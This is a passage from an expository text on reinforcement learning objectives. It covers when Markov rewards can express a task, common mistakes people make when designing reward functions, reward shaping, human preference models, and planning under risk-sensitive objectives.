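She also has to know the environment. If there are several possible environments, she can put the constraints from all of them into one linear program, but a task may have a suitable reward in each environment and none that works in all of them. In Abel and colleagues' example, the agent should take action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2. In one environment this keeps it in room 1, and in the other it keeps it in room 2. No reward for being in a particular room works in both. A reward for the action itself would, so this example depends on the reward being a function of the state alone.

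*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) treats the same problem geometrically. Each policy's visit counts define a point, and a reward function with a pass mark is a flat boundary through the space. One reward can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no weighted average of acceptable points is also a weighted average of unacceptable points. In the feeding task, the point halfway between the two acceptable policies is also halfway between the two unacceptable ones, so no single reward can separate them.

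With Miura's discount factor of γ = 0.9, the cat's discounted total is about 5.3 meals if the robot feeds it every morning, 4.7 if every evening, 10 if both and 0 if neither. Two boundaries are enough to pick out the acceptable policies: the total must be at least 2 and at most 8. Miura proves that enough boundaries can separate any set of deterministic policies from the rest, provided Alice doesn't distinguish between policies with identical visit counts. But a robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to serve each meal has an expected discounted total of 5, so it also meets both requirements, even though the cat would go hungry on about a quarter of days.

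### How common the problem is

Abel and colleagues ran their linear program on random tasks to see whether only contrived tasks lack a suitable reward. Their standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied six properties, including the number of states, the randomness of the environment and the number of acceptable policies, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. More tasks had one under the looser standard, and fewer had one when there were more acceptable policies or the policies were less alike. They caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

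Random sets of policies are a severe test of what per-step rewards can express. If the agent can reach every state, a reward function can make exactly two policies optimal only if they differ in a single state. With four states and three actions, just 8 of the 80 other policies differ from a given policy in only one state. The experiment shows that many tasks are inexpressible, but it doesn't show how often a designer will want one, because people probably don't choose tasks at random.

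A second experiment tested one of the rewards the method produces. The agent had to cross a grid containing a goal and a fire, and it slipped sideways on 35% of moves. The two acceptable policies kept well clear of the fire. Over 50 runs, an agent with the designed reward quickly learned an acceptable policy. An agent with the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, settled on slightly different behaviour. The designed reward had an advantage in this comparison because Alice built it from a list of the acceptable policies.

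### Several goals, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate ask which tasks in three familiar classes can be expressed by a Markov reward. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to put the best one first.

Suppose Alice ranks policies by applying a rule to their expected returns on several reward functions. If a single Markov reward gives the same ranking, then so does some weighted sum of her reward functions with fixed weights. This excludes many natural rules. For example, the robot may have ten portions to share between a cat and a dog, while the owner cares about whichever animal gets less. Giving everything to one animal scores 0, and an even split scores 5. Under a weighted sum, the even split is worth the average of the two extremes, so it cannot beat both. A single Markov reward can express the owner's rule only when one of the rewards is never higher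 than the others under any policy, because that reward alone then decides the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove similar results for goals in strict order of priority and for goals with minimum thresholds.

*Risk.* A person may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the points. The certain option is then worth about 2.2 and the gamble about 1.7. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of another reward's return, or to any other function of it that does more than rescale it or add a constant. A Markov reward fails here because a step's value depends on how much the agent has already earned. The first point adds 1 to the square root, and the second adds only about 0.4.

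The proof requires γ to be at least 0.5, which it nearly always is in practice. It also covers every conceivable history, including those the environment makes impossible. If the environment branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state, each state has only one possible past, so Alice can build the square root into the rewards. She would need a detailed map of the environment, and her rewards would be wrong in a different one.

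Some tasks depend on what the agent could do, such as when an owner wants the robot always to be *able* to get back to its charger, whether or not it goes. Skalse and Abate call these tasks *modal*. For any one environment, Alice can list the places the robot can't get back from and attach a penalty to them. If she moves the robot to another flat, the list may be wrong. If the task really does depend on the environment, no single Markov reward works in every environment. This failure is weaker than the one in the feeding task, but it matters when engineers train a robot in simulation and then use it in a real house.

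### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating objectives, called formalisms. One formalism covers another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determine whether the first formalism covers the second for all 289 ordered pairs. They consider only stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone, possibly with some randomness.

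General fitness functions cover several of the better-known alternatives:

- ordinary Markov rewards with a constant discount;
- *reward machines*, which add a small memory of past events and change the reward function according to what has happened;
- *linear temporal logic*, which judges a history true or false by a formula built from terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until";
- the average reward per step in the long run.

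Of these four, only reward machines cover one of the others, namely Markov rewards. A discounted reward can't express the temporal logic formula "eventually leave the charger", for example. A robot that leaves with a tiny probability at each step is certain to leave eventually and scores 1, while a robot that never leaves scores 0. Under a discounted reward, such a small change in the policy can only change the value slightly, so the value can't jump from 0 to 1. A temporal logic formula gives a history only 0 or 1, so it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment. The long-run average ignores anything that happens only at the start.

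A general fitness function is no more expressive than an ordinary return with an arbitrary function applied to it. This is because the rewards can be chosen so that every history has a different return, which the function can then map to that history's score. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this needs numbers of unlimited precision, which no computer has. They also argue that no formalism is both broadly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

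Fitness functions have limits too. Suppose an owner wants at least a 90% chance of a good week and doesn't care about improvement beyond that. Policies with a 90% and a 100% chance should then tie, and both should beat a policy with an 80% chance. But if every good week has one score and every bad week another, the 90% policy's expected score is halfway between the other two, so it can't tie with the 100% policy and beat the 80% one. Subramani and colleagues prove that some threshold goals of this kind have no fitness function.

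### Why remembering the past is not always enough

The same argument rules out a large class of policy-level objectives. Write P(h) for the probability that a policy produces the history h. The policy's expected fitness is

Σ P(h) × F(h), summed over all histories

This expression is linear in the probabilities. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin on its first day and then follows policy A or policy B for life. Each history's probability is the average of its probabilities under A and B, so the robot's expected fitness is the average of its expected fitness under A and B. Letting rewards depend on the past doesn't change this, because their sum over a history is another F(h).

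Variance is not linear in this way. Suppose one robot always serves two meals a week, another always serves six, and a third tosses a coin on its first day to decide which of them to imitate. The variance in weekly meals is 0 for each of the first two and 4 for the third. An owner who cares only about predictability ranks the first two equally and the third below them. But any fitness function that gives the first two the same expected score must also give that score to the third.

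Ranking policies by entropy breaks the rule in the other direction. If the owner of the patrol robot ranks policies by the entropy of their average visits, tossing a coin between the two rooms beats always choosing the same one. No expected score can rank a mixture above both of its parts.

The score these objectives give to one history depends on what the policy does in others. Small changes can remove this dependence and turn the objectives into ordinary fitness functions. The variance of the number of meals n is the expected squared distance of n from the policy's own average. The owner can replace that average with a fixed target, such as five meals a week, which gives the fitness function −(n − 5)². Similarly, the owner can score the entropy of each history separately and then average the scores.

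Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent whose goal is a high total reward with little variance. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is exactly 1. Choosing the opposite is better if the objective subtracts more than 2 points per unit of variance, but it requires remembering the first number. Bowling and colleagues say that adding memory to the state overcomes the problem. This lets a Markov reward make the best policy optimal, but it doesn't let one reproduce the whole ranking of policies, because variance isn't linear in the probabilities of histories.

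### Goals about outcomes and goals about policies

Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by lists of acceptable policies. If the goal specifies what to do in each state, achieving it takes little more intelligence than following instructions. They prefer to define goals by outcomes, so two policies that produce the same histories must be equally good.

This rules out one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which a robot never enters the attic and its owner accepts only policies under which it would turn left there. No reward function can distinguish these policies from ones under which it would turn right, because the robot never receives any reward in the attic. Bowling and colleagues reply that the difference never affects what happens, so it isn't part of a goal. If the owner cares because the robot might get into the attic one day, then the attic is reachable and the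 example no longer applies.

The objection fails for the XOR task, because the owner can state the task entirely in outcomes. A day with one meal is better than a day with two or none, so serving the evening meal is better only if the morning meal was skipped. The Markov Reward Theorem's fifth axiom rules out preferences that reverse depending on what happened earlier. The objection also fails for the task of moving in one direction, because a history shows whether the robot turned. A per-step reward can express both tasks once the state includes a little memory.

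Per-step rewards also can't express goals that limit an average, but for a different reason, which is that these goals violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. For example, the robot might have to play with the cat as much as possible while using no more power on average than a solar panel supplies.

| Plan | Hours of play | Power left over |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
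| C | 0 | 1 |

The owner prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. If a coin instead decides between A and C, or between B and C, both lotteries stay within the limit on average, but the one with B gives 1.5 hours of play and the one with A gives only 0.5. The owner therefore prefers the lottery with B, and the independence axiom forbids this reversal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that their account doesn't cover some constrained goals. Subramani and colleagues ask whether goals like this are unreasonable or the axioms are too strict. Budgets that only have to balance on average are common, which is some reason to doubt the axiom here.

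The next table shows which tasks a fitness function can state when a Markov reward on the original states cannot.

| Task | Markov reward on the original states | Fitness function |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the cat once a day | no, unless the state records the morning meal | yes |
| Always move in one direction | no, unless the state records the first move | yes |
| Maximise the expected square root of the return | generally no, unless the state records the running total | yes |
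| Always be able to reach the charger | a different one for each environment | a different one for each environment |
| Would turn left in an attic it never enters | no | no |
| Raise the lower of two expected returns | generally no | generally no |
| Keep the variance of the return low | generally no | generally no |

The charger task needs a different fitness function for each environment. A history shows the rooms and actions but not whether a door would have opened, so the same history can be safe in one flat and unsafe in another.

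Recent work has mainly added alternatives to Markov reward. Abel and Ho class average reward, constrained goals, strict priorities, temporal logic and programs that produce rewards as more expressive than Markov reward. This conflicts with the finding of Subramani and colleagues that average reward and discounted Markov reward can each produce rankings the other cannot. Abel and Ho also point to 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues, who add a "stock" to the state so that an agent can pursue goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

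## How people misstate tasks, step by step and as wholes

Many tasks have a correct per-step reward, but designers still write the wrong one. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people try to write a reward function for a task small enough for the researchers to check every answer. The participants came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning.

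### A hungry agent and four numbers

The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. This world is adapted from the 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto. Fitness is again the number of steps without hunger, here out of 200.

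Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct choice was to give 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. This is the fitness function written as a per-step reward, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. All but one of the participants wrote something more elaborate.

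Booth and colleagues then computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward and measured that behaviour's fitness. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The instructions were to write a reward that works in any layout, so the other 16 participants, or 53%, had failed to encode the task.

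### Rating moments and adding them up

The participants talked as they worked, and 83% described rating how good it is to be in each state. One, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger.

| State | P25's reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
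| Neither | 1 |

These are reasonable ratings of single moments, but the algorithm adds them up. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the four-by-four grid. On a fairly lucky trip, the agent walks to the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, then gets thirsty and walks back. Over these 28 steps it earns roughly

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is thirsty on about three steps in 28, so it earns

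25 × 0.3 − 3 × 1 = 4.5

The second agent earns more reward than the first, even though its fitness is 0 and the first agent's is 10. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy under P25's reward is to drink forever. If P25 had entered −0.3 instead of 0.3, the totals would have been −1.7 for the trip and −10.5 for staying put.

Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and knowing this did not guarantee success. P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but P23's final reward function gave that state 0.5 and failed when the food and water were far apart. Booth and colleagues note that non-experts who train agents by giving feedback have been similarly short-sighted.

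### Rewards tuned to one learner

In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They try a reward, watch what the agent learns and adjust the numbers. A reward designed this way can overfit, working well with one algorithm and its settings but badly with others.

Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting in the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout. They retrained agents on every reward these people had tried, using three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the participants (68%) had rejected a reward that did far better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. With one algorithm, for example, a reward that P20 abandoned led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over training, while P20's final choice led to about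 1,000. This measure doesn't show that the final choice worked better with the participant's own settings, so some of the 15 may have chosen badly rather than overfitted.

A larger computer experiment by Booth and colleagues avoids that problem. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by the fitness the agents achieved, and repeated this with different settings. The rankings barely agreed. Agreement between rankings from different discount factors (γ) was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. One reward function produced about 94,000 steps without hunger when γ was 0.8 and about 13,000 when γ was 0.99. A researcher who tunes a reward function with one algorithm and then uses it to compare several has therefore probably favoured the algorithm used for tuning.

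### When a crash scores better than staying parked

The grid is artificial, but Knox and colleagues found similar mistakes in published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. One of their checks compares two histories. In the first, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the second, but of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher score. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.)

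The cause is again that rewards are added up. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing. A car that completes all four stretches and crashes finishes with 3 points, while a parked car has 0. One of the published rewards gives up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at top speed outweigh a crash.

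The other two reward functions had the order right, so Knox and colleagues tested how much risk they would tolerate. By the continuity axiom, driving and staying parked must be equally good at some probability of success, p:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a history. In the earlier driving example, the two tie when one trip in six ends in a crash, so that reward function approves of any car that completes more than five trips per crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one collision every 55 km. To require 100,000 km between collisions, the designer would have to lower the score for a crash from −50 to about −100,000.

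Knox and colleagues compared the nine published rewards with American accident figures. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver and still count as acceptable.

A learning agent crashes often at first, so if it faces a realistic penalty for crashing, it may learn never to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

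Both checks require the designer to think about whole histories, and there is some evidence that this helps. Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the hungry agent and asked which of each pair matched an expert's ranking of 12 histories. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time unaided, and 93% of the time when they could also see the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well each reward reproduces the expert's ranking. But the "expert" ranking came from the fitness function, so it had none of the mistakes a real expert might make.

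### Hints that change the task

Thirteen of the 19 driving papers also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. This is *reward shaping*, adding rewards to guide an agent while it learns. A penalty for changing lanes may speed up learning, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

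The best-known example of shaping going wrong is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), where Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in circles. It earns a reward on the part of each lap that heads towards the goal, so if there is no penalty for riding away, it can collect rewards for ever without arriving.

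The remedy is to charge for moving away exactly what the agent earned for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be minus the distance to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, riding from 30 metres away to 20 gives a reward of 10 and riding back gives −10, so the rewards over a full lap sum to zero.

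The same cancellation works for any history and any discount. Each step's extra reward, discounted back to the start, is as follows:

| Step | Discounted extra reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| 2 | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| 3 | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

The first term in each row cancels the second term in the row below, so the sum after H steps is γ^HΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). If the agent runs forever with γ below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γ^HΦ(s_H) shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, the designer can remove this term by giving the final state a potential of 0. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change. Intermediate scores cancelled in the same way when a score for a whole history became a series of rewards.

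Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of shaping reward can make a bad policy look optimal in some environment, so a designer needs to know more about the environment to use one safely. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why potential-based rewards don't change the agent's task. For several common algorithms, adding them has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is.

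Engineers have had this method since 1999, but the driving papers made little use of it. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers that used shaping. None of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints changed the best policy.

### How people judge whole episodes

People can easily compare a crash with a parked car, but they judge less reliably when the histories differ in length or in how they end. In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 volunteers go through two unpleasant trials. In the short one, they held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long one, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

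The long trial included all the pain of the short one plus more, so adding up the discomfort of each moment can't explain this choice. The usual explanation is the *peak-end rule*. *PREFAB* (2026), a study of how people label their own emotions, describes it as the tendency to judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose the colder water hurts 8 out of 10 and the pain falls steadily to 6 by the end of the long trial.

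| Trial | Total discomfort | Average of worst and last moments |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 × 8 = 480 | 8 |
| Long | 480 + 30 × 7 = 690 | 7 |

The right-hand column is a valid fitness function, but it may not be the one a designer wants. A hospital robot trained on patients' recollections could learn to prolong a painful procedure so that it ended gently. Whether that would be a mistake depends on which matters more, the patient's pain or their memory of it, and the experiment can't settle that. It does show that people's scores for whole episodes can differ from the sum of what they felt at each moment. However, most of the evidence concerns single, separate experiences, and *PREFAB* notes that continuous episodes with several overlapping events are a different case.

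Collecting ratings at every moment causes other problems. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) recorded continuous feedback from 50 people watching agents perform. Within a single run, the same person often gave very different scores to stretches of behaviour that looked almost identical. *Pref-GUIDE* treats this as inconsistency, but some raters may have been taking earlier events into account. A Markov reward cannot depend on those events unless the state records them.

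Agents that learn from per-step rewards can overweight peaks too. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) describes this bias in deep reinforcement learning methods that spread credit back over recent steps without adjusting for how variable their updates are. It also offers the bias as an explanation of the human peak-end rule, but that claim is much more speculative.

### Do raters add up the steps?

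Engineers often avoid writing a reward function by learning one from people's choices. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and the algorithm looks for per-step rewards that would explain many such choices. The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger total, with some random error:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(total of A − total of B))

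Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested this assumption. They taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, gaining and losing money on the way, and collected 1,812 choices between clips from 50 of them. Their rival hypothesis was that people judge a clip by its *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible play. When actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

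V(start) − [total reward + V(end)]

where V is the best total the van can still achieve from a given position.

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the van starts five steps from its destination. In the first clip it drives two steps closer, and in the second it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but the first has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Most people would presumably choose the first clip, as regret predicts but total reward does not.

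Regret predicted the real choices modestly better than the total did. Its average prediction error was 0.57, against 0.62 for the total and 0.69 for pure guessing. These errors correspond to giving the person's actual choice a probability of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. In comparisons with the same difference in totals, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more.

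Small later studies with real raters also find a gap between totals and judgements. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants often gave different ratings to histories with similar returns. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed its five volunteers each clip's total as a tiebreaker, but in some comparisons most of them still chose the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to language models, on the grounds that people judge unfinished reasoning by where it seems to be heading.

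People's judgements also depend on how the researcher asks. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a similar delivery game. Showing people each clip's total reward moved their choices towards the total, and showing them regret moved their choices towards regret, although nobody had told them to use the numbers. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" also moved choices slightly towards the total. Yet regret seems to come more naturally. In one experiment, with ten people in each group, regret fitted the choices of untrained people better than the total fitted the choices of people trained to add up rewards.

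Regret is the sum of how far the action at each step fell short of the best one available, so raters who follow regret are adding up the quality of decisions. The experts who designed rewards for the hungry agent also rated steps one at a time, but they rated how good it was to be in each state.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines how an algorithm that treats these judgements as rewards may learn the wrong thing. In the lecture mentioned above, Knox describes a grid where each step towards the goal earns 0 and every other step earns −1. The agent earns the most by taking the shortest route. But the reward describes the route rather than the destination, so if the goal moves, the agent will keep heading for the goal's old location.

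None of this shows that people reject sums when they judge complete histories. A clip leaves out what happens after it ends, but regret takes that future into account. If two histories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and actions have deterministic results, regret and total reward always rank them the same way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore simulates people who compare full histories instead of clips. However, each comparison then covers many more steps, so it is harder to work out which of them made the difference.

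## What planning loses when the objective is not a sum

A designer who has stated a task correctly still has to find a policy that does it well. If the objective is a sum of rewards and the designer knows how the environment works, they can find one efficiently by working backwards from the last step. This method doesn't work for most other objectives.

### Working backwards from the last step

Suppose a solar-powered robot has three chances to charge its battery before nightfall.

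- *Morning*: it drives to the shed, collecting 2 units of charge on the way, or to the lawn, collecting 1.
- *Midday*: the shed is in the shade and gives nothing. The lawn gives 6 units if the sky is clear and 1 if it is cloudy, and the two are equally likely.
- *Afternoon*: back at the house, the robot can plug into a weak socket for a certain 3 units, or wait on the terrace for a 40% chance of 8 units and otherwise get nothing.

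The robot's state records the time and place but not the charge. The owner wants as much charge as possible on average. In the afternoon the terrace gives 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 units on average, which is more than the socket gives. Every afternoon is therefore worth 3.2 units to a robot that chooses well. The planner adds 3.2 to what the robot collects at midday, then uses the midday totals to choose what the robot does in the morning.

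| Time and place | Choice | Charge now | Charge later | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, house | socket | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Afternoon, house | terrace | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Midday, shed | none | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Midday, lawn | none | 3.5 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Morning | shed | 2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Morning | lawn | 1 | 6.7 | 7.7 |

The shed pays more at first, but the lawn is better by 2.5 units over the day. Each row applies the Bellman equation, which for the best policy is

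V(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of r(s, a) + the average of V(s′)

where s′ is the next state. Engineers call this method *dynamic programming*. It is cheap because the planner never has to list whole histories. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 800 action values to compute, but about 10^32 possible histories.

The resulting policy needs only the current state and the time as inputs. The charge the robot has already collected adds the same amount to every remaining option, so it can't change which one is best. If the robot runs forever with a constant discount, the policy needs only the current state.

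A designer can also inspect the values in the table and see that the terrace is better than the socket by only 0.2 units. The choice would reverse if the chance of sun fell below 37.5%.

### A target of ten units

Now suppose the robot needs 10 units to run through the night, and any surplus is useless. A day's fitness is 1 if the total reaches 10 and 0 otherwise, so the robot should maximise its chance of reaching 10. A robot that went to the lawn arrives at the house with either 7 units or 2.

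| Charge on arrival | Chance of reaching 10 with the socket | Chance of reaching 10 on the terrace |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% |

With 7 units the socket is best, but with 2, only the terrace can succeed. The time and place are the same in both rows, so the best action depends on the past. A robot that goes to the lawn and then chooses according to its charge succeeds on 70% of days. If it can't take its charge into account, its best policy is to always use the socket, which succeeds on 50%. The policy with the highest average charge succeeds on only 40%.

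Working backwards fails at the first calculation, where the planner works out how likely each afternoon option is to supply 10 units. The socket gives 3 and the terrace at most 8, so both options get a value of 0 and the planner has nothing useful to carry back to midday. Adding the running total to the state would fix the method, but the planner would then need a separate value for every possible total.

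This problem also arises without sharp targets. An owner who values charge by its square root should want the robot to use the socket if it has 7 units but wait on the terrace if it has 20.

### Plans that are not worth continuing

The robot with a target needs a memory, but it never has a reason to change its plan. Some objectives lead to *time inconsistency*, where a plan that is best in the morning can stop being the best by the afternoon even though nothing unexpected has happened.

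It can arise when a designer cares especially about bad outcomes. A common measure of tail risk is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes up to a chosen share of all outcomes. Suppose the owner wants the highest average charge over the worst half of days. The best plans send the robot to the lawn and, if midday is clear, have it use the socket, for a total of 10. They differ in what the robot does if midday is cloudy.

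| After a cloudy midday | Possible totals | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| socket | 10 or 5, equally likely | 5 |
| terrace | 10 on 70% of days, 2 on 30% | (0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.5 = 5.2 |

In the morning, the better plan is to wait on the terrace if clouds come. But suppose the clouds have come, the robot has 2 units, and it applies the same rule to the outcomes that are still possible. It now prefers the socket, which gives a total of 5 for certain, because the terrace gives a total of only 2 in the worst half of cases.

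This happens because the worst half has changed. When the robot plans in the morning, the worst half consists of all the cloudy days, so it judges the terrace by its average over those days. Once the clouds have arrived, it considers only the worst half of cloudy days.

Penalizing variance causes similar trouble. Suppose the owner scores a policy by its average charge minus half the variance, and the robot may also stay unplugged in the afternoon. The best morning plan is to go to the lawn, then stay unplugged after a clear midday and use the socket after a cloudy one. This gives totals of 7 and 5, with an average of 6, a variance of 1 and a score of 5.5. If the robot used the socket on clear days too, the totals would be 10 and 5, and the score would fall to about 4.4.

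But when the robot comes back from a clear midday with 7 units, its own rule favors using the socket. It is certain to end with 10 units if it uses the socket and 7 if it refuses, so using it scores higher. The only reason to refuse was to bring the totals on clear days closer to those on cloudy days, which no longer matters once the robot knows the day is clear. A designer who expects the robot to re-plan would do better to send it to the shed and then the socket, which always gives a total of 5 and so scores 5.

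The designer must therefore either make the robot keep to the morning's plan or accept a worse score by the morning's standard. Expected fitness avoids this choice because it satisfies the independence axiom, which rules out such changes of plan. CVaR and variance both violate the axiom.

### Which objectives allow exact backward planning

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out which objectives dynamic programming can optimise exactly. They consider a known environment, a finite horizon and an undiscounted return. The objective may be any function of the return's probability distribution, such as its mean, median or CVaR.

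They allow the planner more information than usual. In place of one average per state, the planner keeps the full distribution of future rewards, an approach called *distributional reinforcement learning*. At each state, starting from the last step, it picks the action whose distribution scores best. Marthe and colleagues ask for which objectives this always produces the best policy, whatever the environment. They prove that any such objective must have two properties:

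- *Independence*, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom: mixing two distributions with the same third one does not reverse their order.
- *Translation*: if one distribution scores higher than another, adding the same constant to every outcome does not reverse the order.

The solar robot's objectives fail these tests. The CVaR rule violates independence because it ranks a certain 5 above the terrace's gamble between 2 and 10, but ranks the gamble higher when each option is replaced by a coin flip between that option and 10. The target rule violates translation because it ranks the terrace above the socket when the robot has 2 units, but ranks the socket higher when 5 units are added to every outcome.

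The main theorem is that the only continuous objectives that pass are the average return and the *exponential utilities*,

U(R) = (1/λ) × log E[e^(λR)]

where R is the return and λ is any number except 0, along with any other formula that ranks policies in the same way. A negative λ makes the agent cautious, and a positive one makes it seek risk. As λ approaches 0, the utility approaches the plain average. "Continuous" here means that a slight shift in the distribution can change the score only slightly. The target of 10 units is not continuous, because a total of 9.99 fails and 10 succeeds, but the translation property rules it out anyway. The median and other quantiles are not continuous either, and they fail independence.

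Exponential utilities work because e^(λ(c + x)) = e^(λc) × e^(λx). Charge c that the robot has already collected multiplies every option by the same factor, so it can't affect the choice. With λ = −0.1, the socket is worth 3 and the terrace about 2.5, whether the robot has 2 units or 7. With λ = 0.1, the terrace is worth about 4. However, an agent with an exponential utility can't adjust its attitude to risk according to how much it already has, as it would need to do to meet a target.

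These utilities are less of an exception to the rule about sums than they seem. For a cautious agent, maximising U is the same as maximising the average of 1 − e^(λR). If the next reward is x and the return after it is R, then

1 − e^(λ(x + R)) = (1 − e^(λx)) + e^(λx) × (1 − e^(λR))

This has the form of the Markov Reward Theorem, with 1 − e^(λx) as the reward for the step and e^(λx) as its discount. An exponential utility is therefore still a discounted sum, but the discount varies from step to step. The all-success objective has a similar form, so it is easy to plan for in a known environment. However, Ren and Xie prove that learning it from recorded outcomes may take on the order of 2^H histories.

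The theorem does not hold for returns with a constant discount factor below 1. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so over time an agent with a fixed λ behaves more and more as if it cared only about the average return. Marthe and colleagues describe a 1987 method that addresses this by using a different utility function at each step. The best policy then depends on the time as well as the state.

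A designer can check the risk of a fixed policy even when no exact backward method will find the safest one. A planner can work backwards to compute the policy's variance exactly by tracking the average return and the average squared return. For CVaR, it can approximate the distribution of returns with a limited number of equally likely values. Marthe and colleagues show that the error in this approximation grows at most with the square of the horizon, and they saw this growth in a test on a chain of 70 random rewards.

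Keeping the full distribution doesn't widen the range of objectives that backward planning can optimise, because it describes only the future. Even a perfect weather forecast wouldn't show whether the solar robot has 2 units or 7. Some deep learning methods nevertheless choose actions by risk measures that don't meet the theorem's conditions. They aren't guaranteed to find the best policy for those measures, though in some experiments they have learned faster and achieved a higher average return.

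### One life or many

Objectives based on how often an agent visits each state, like the patrol robot's, can make memory necessary, but only if the designer scores each life separately.

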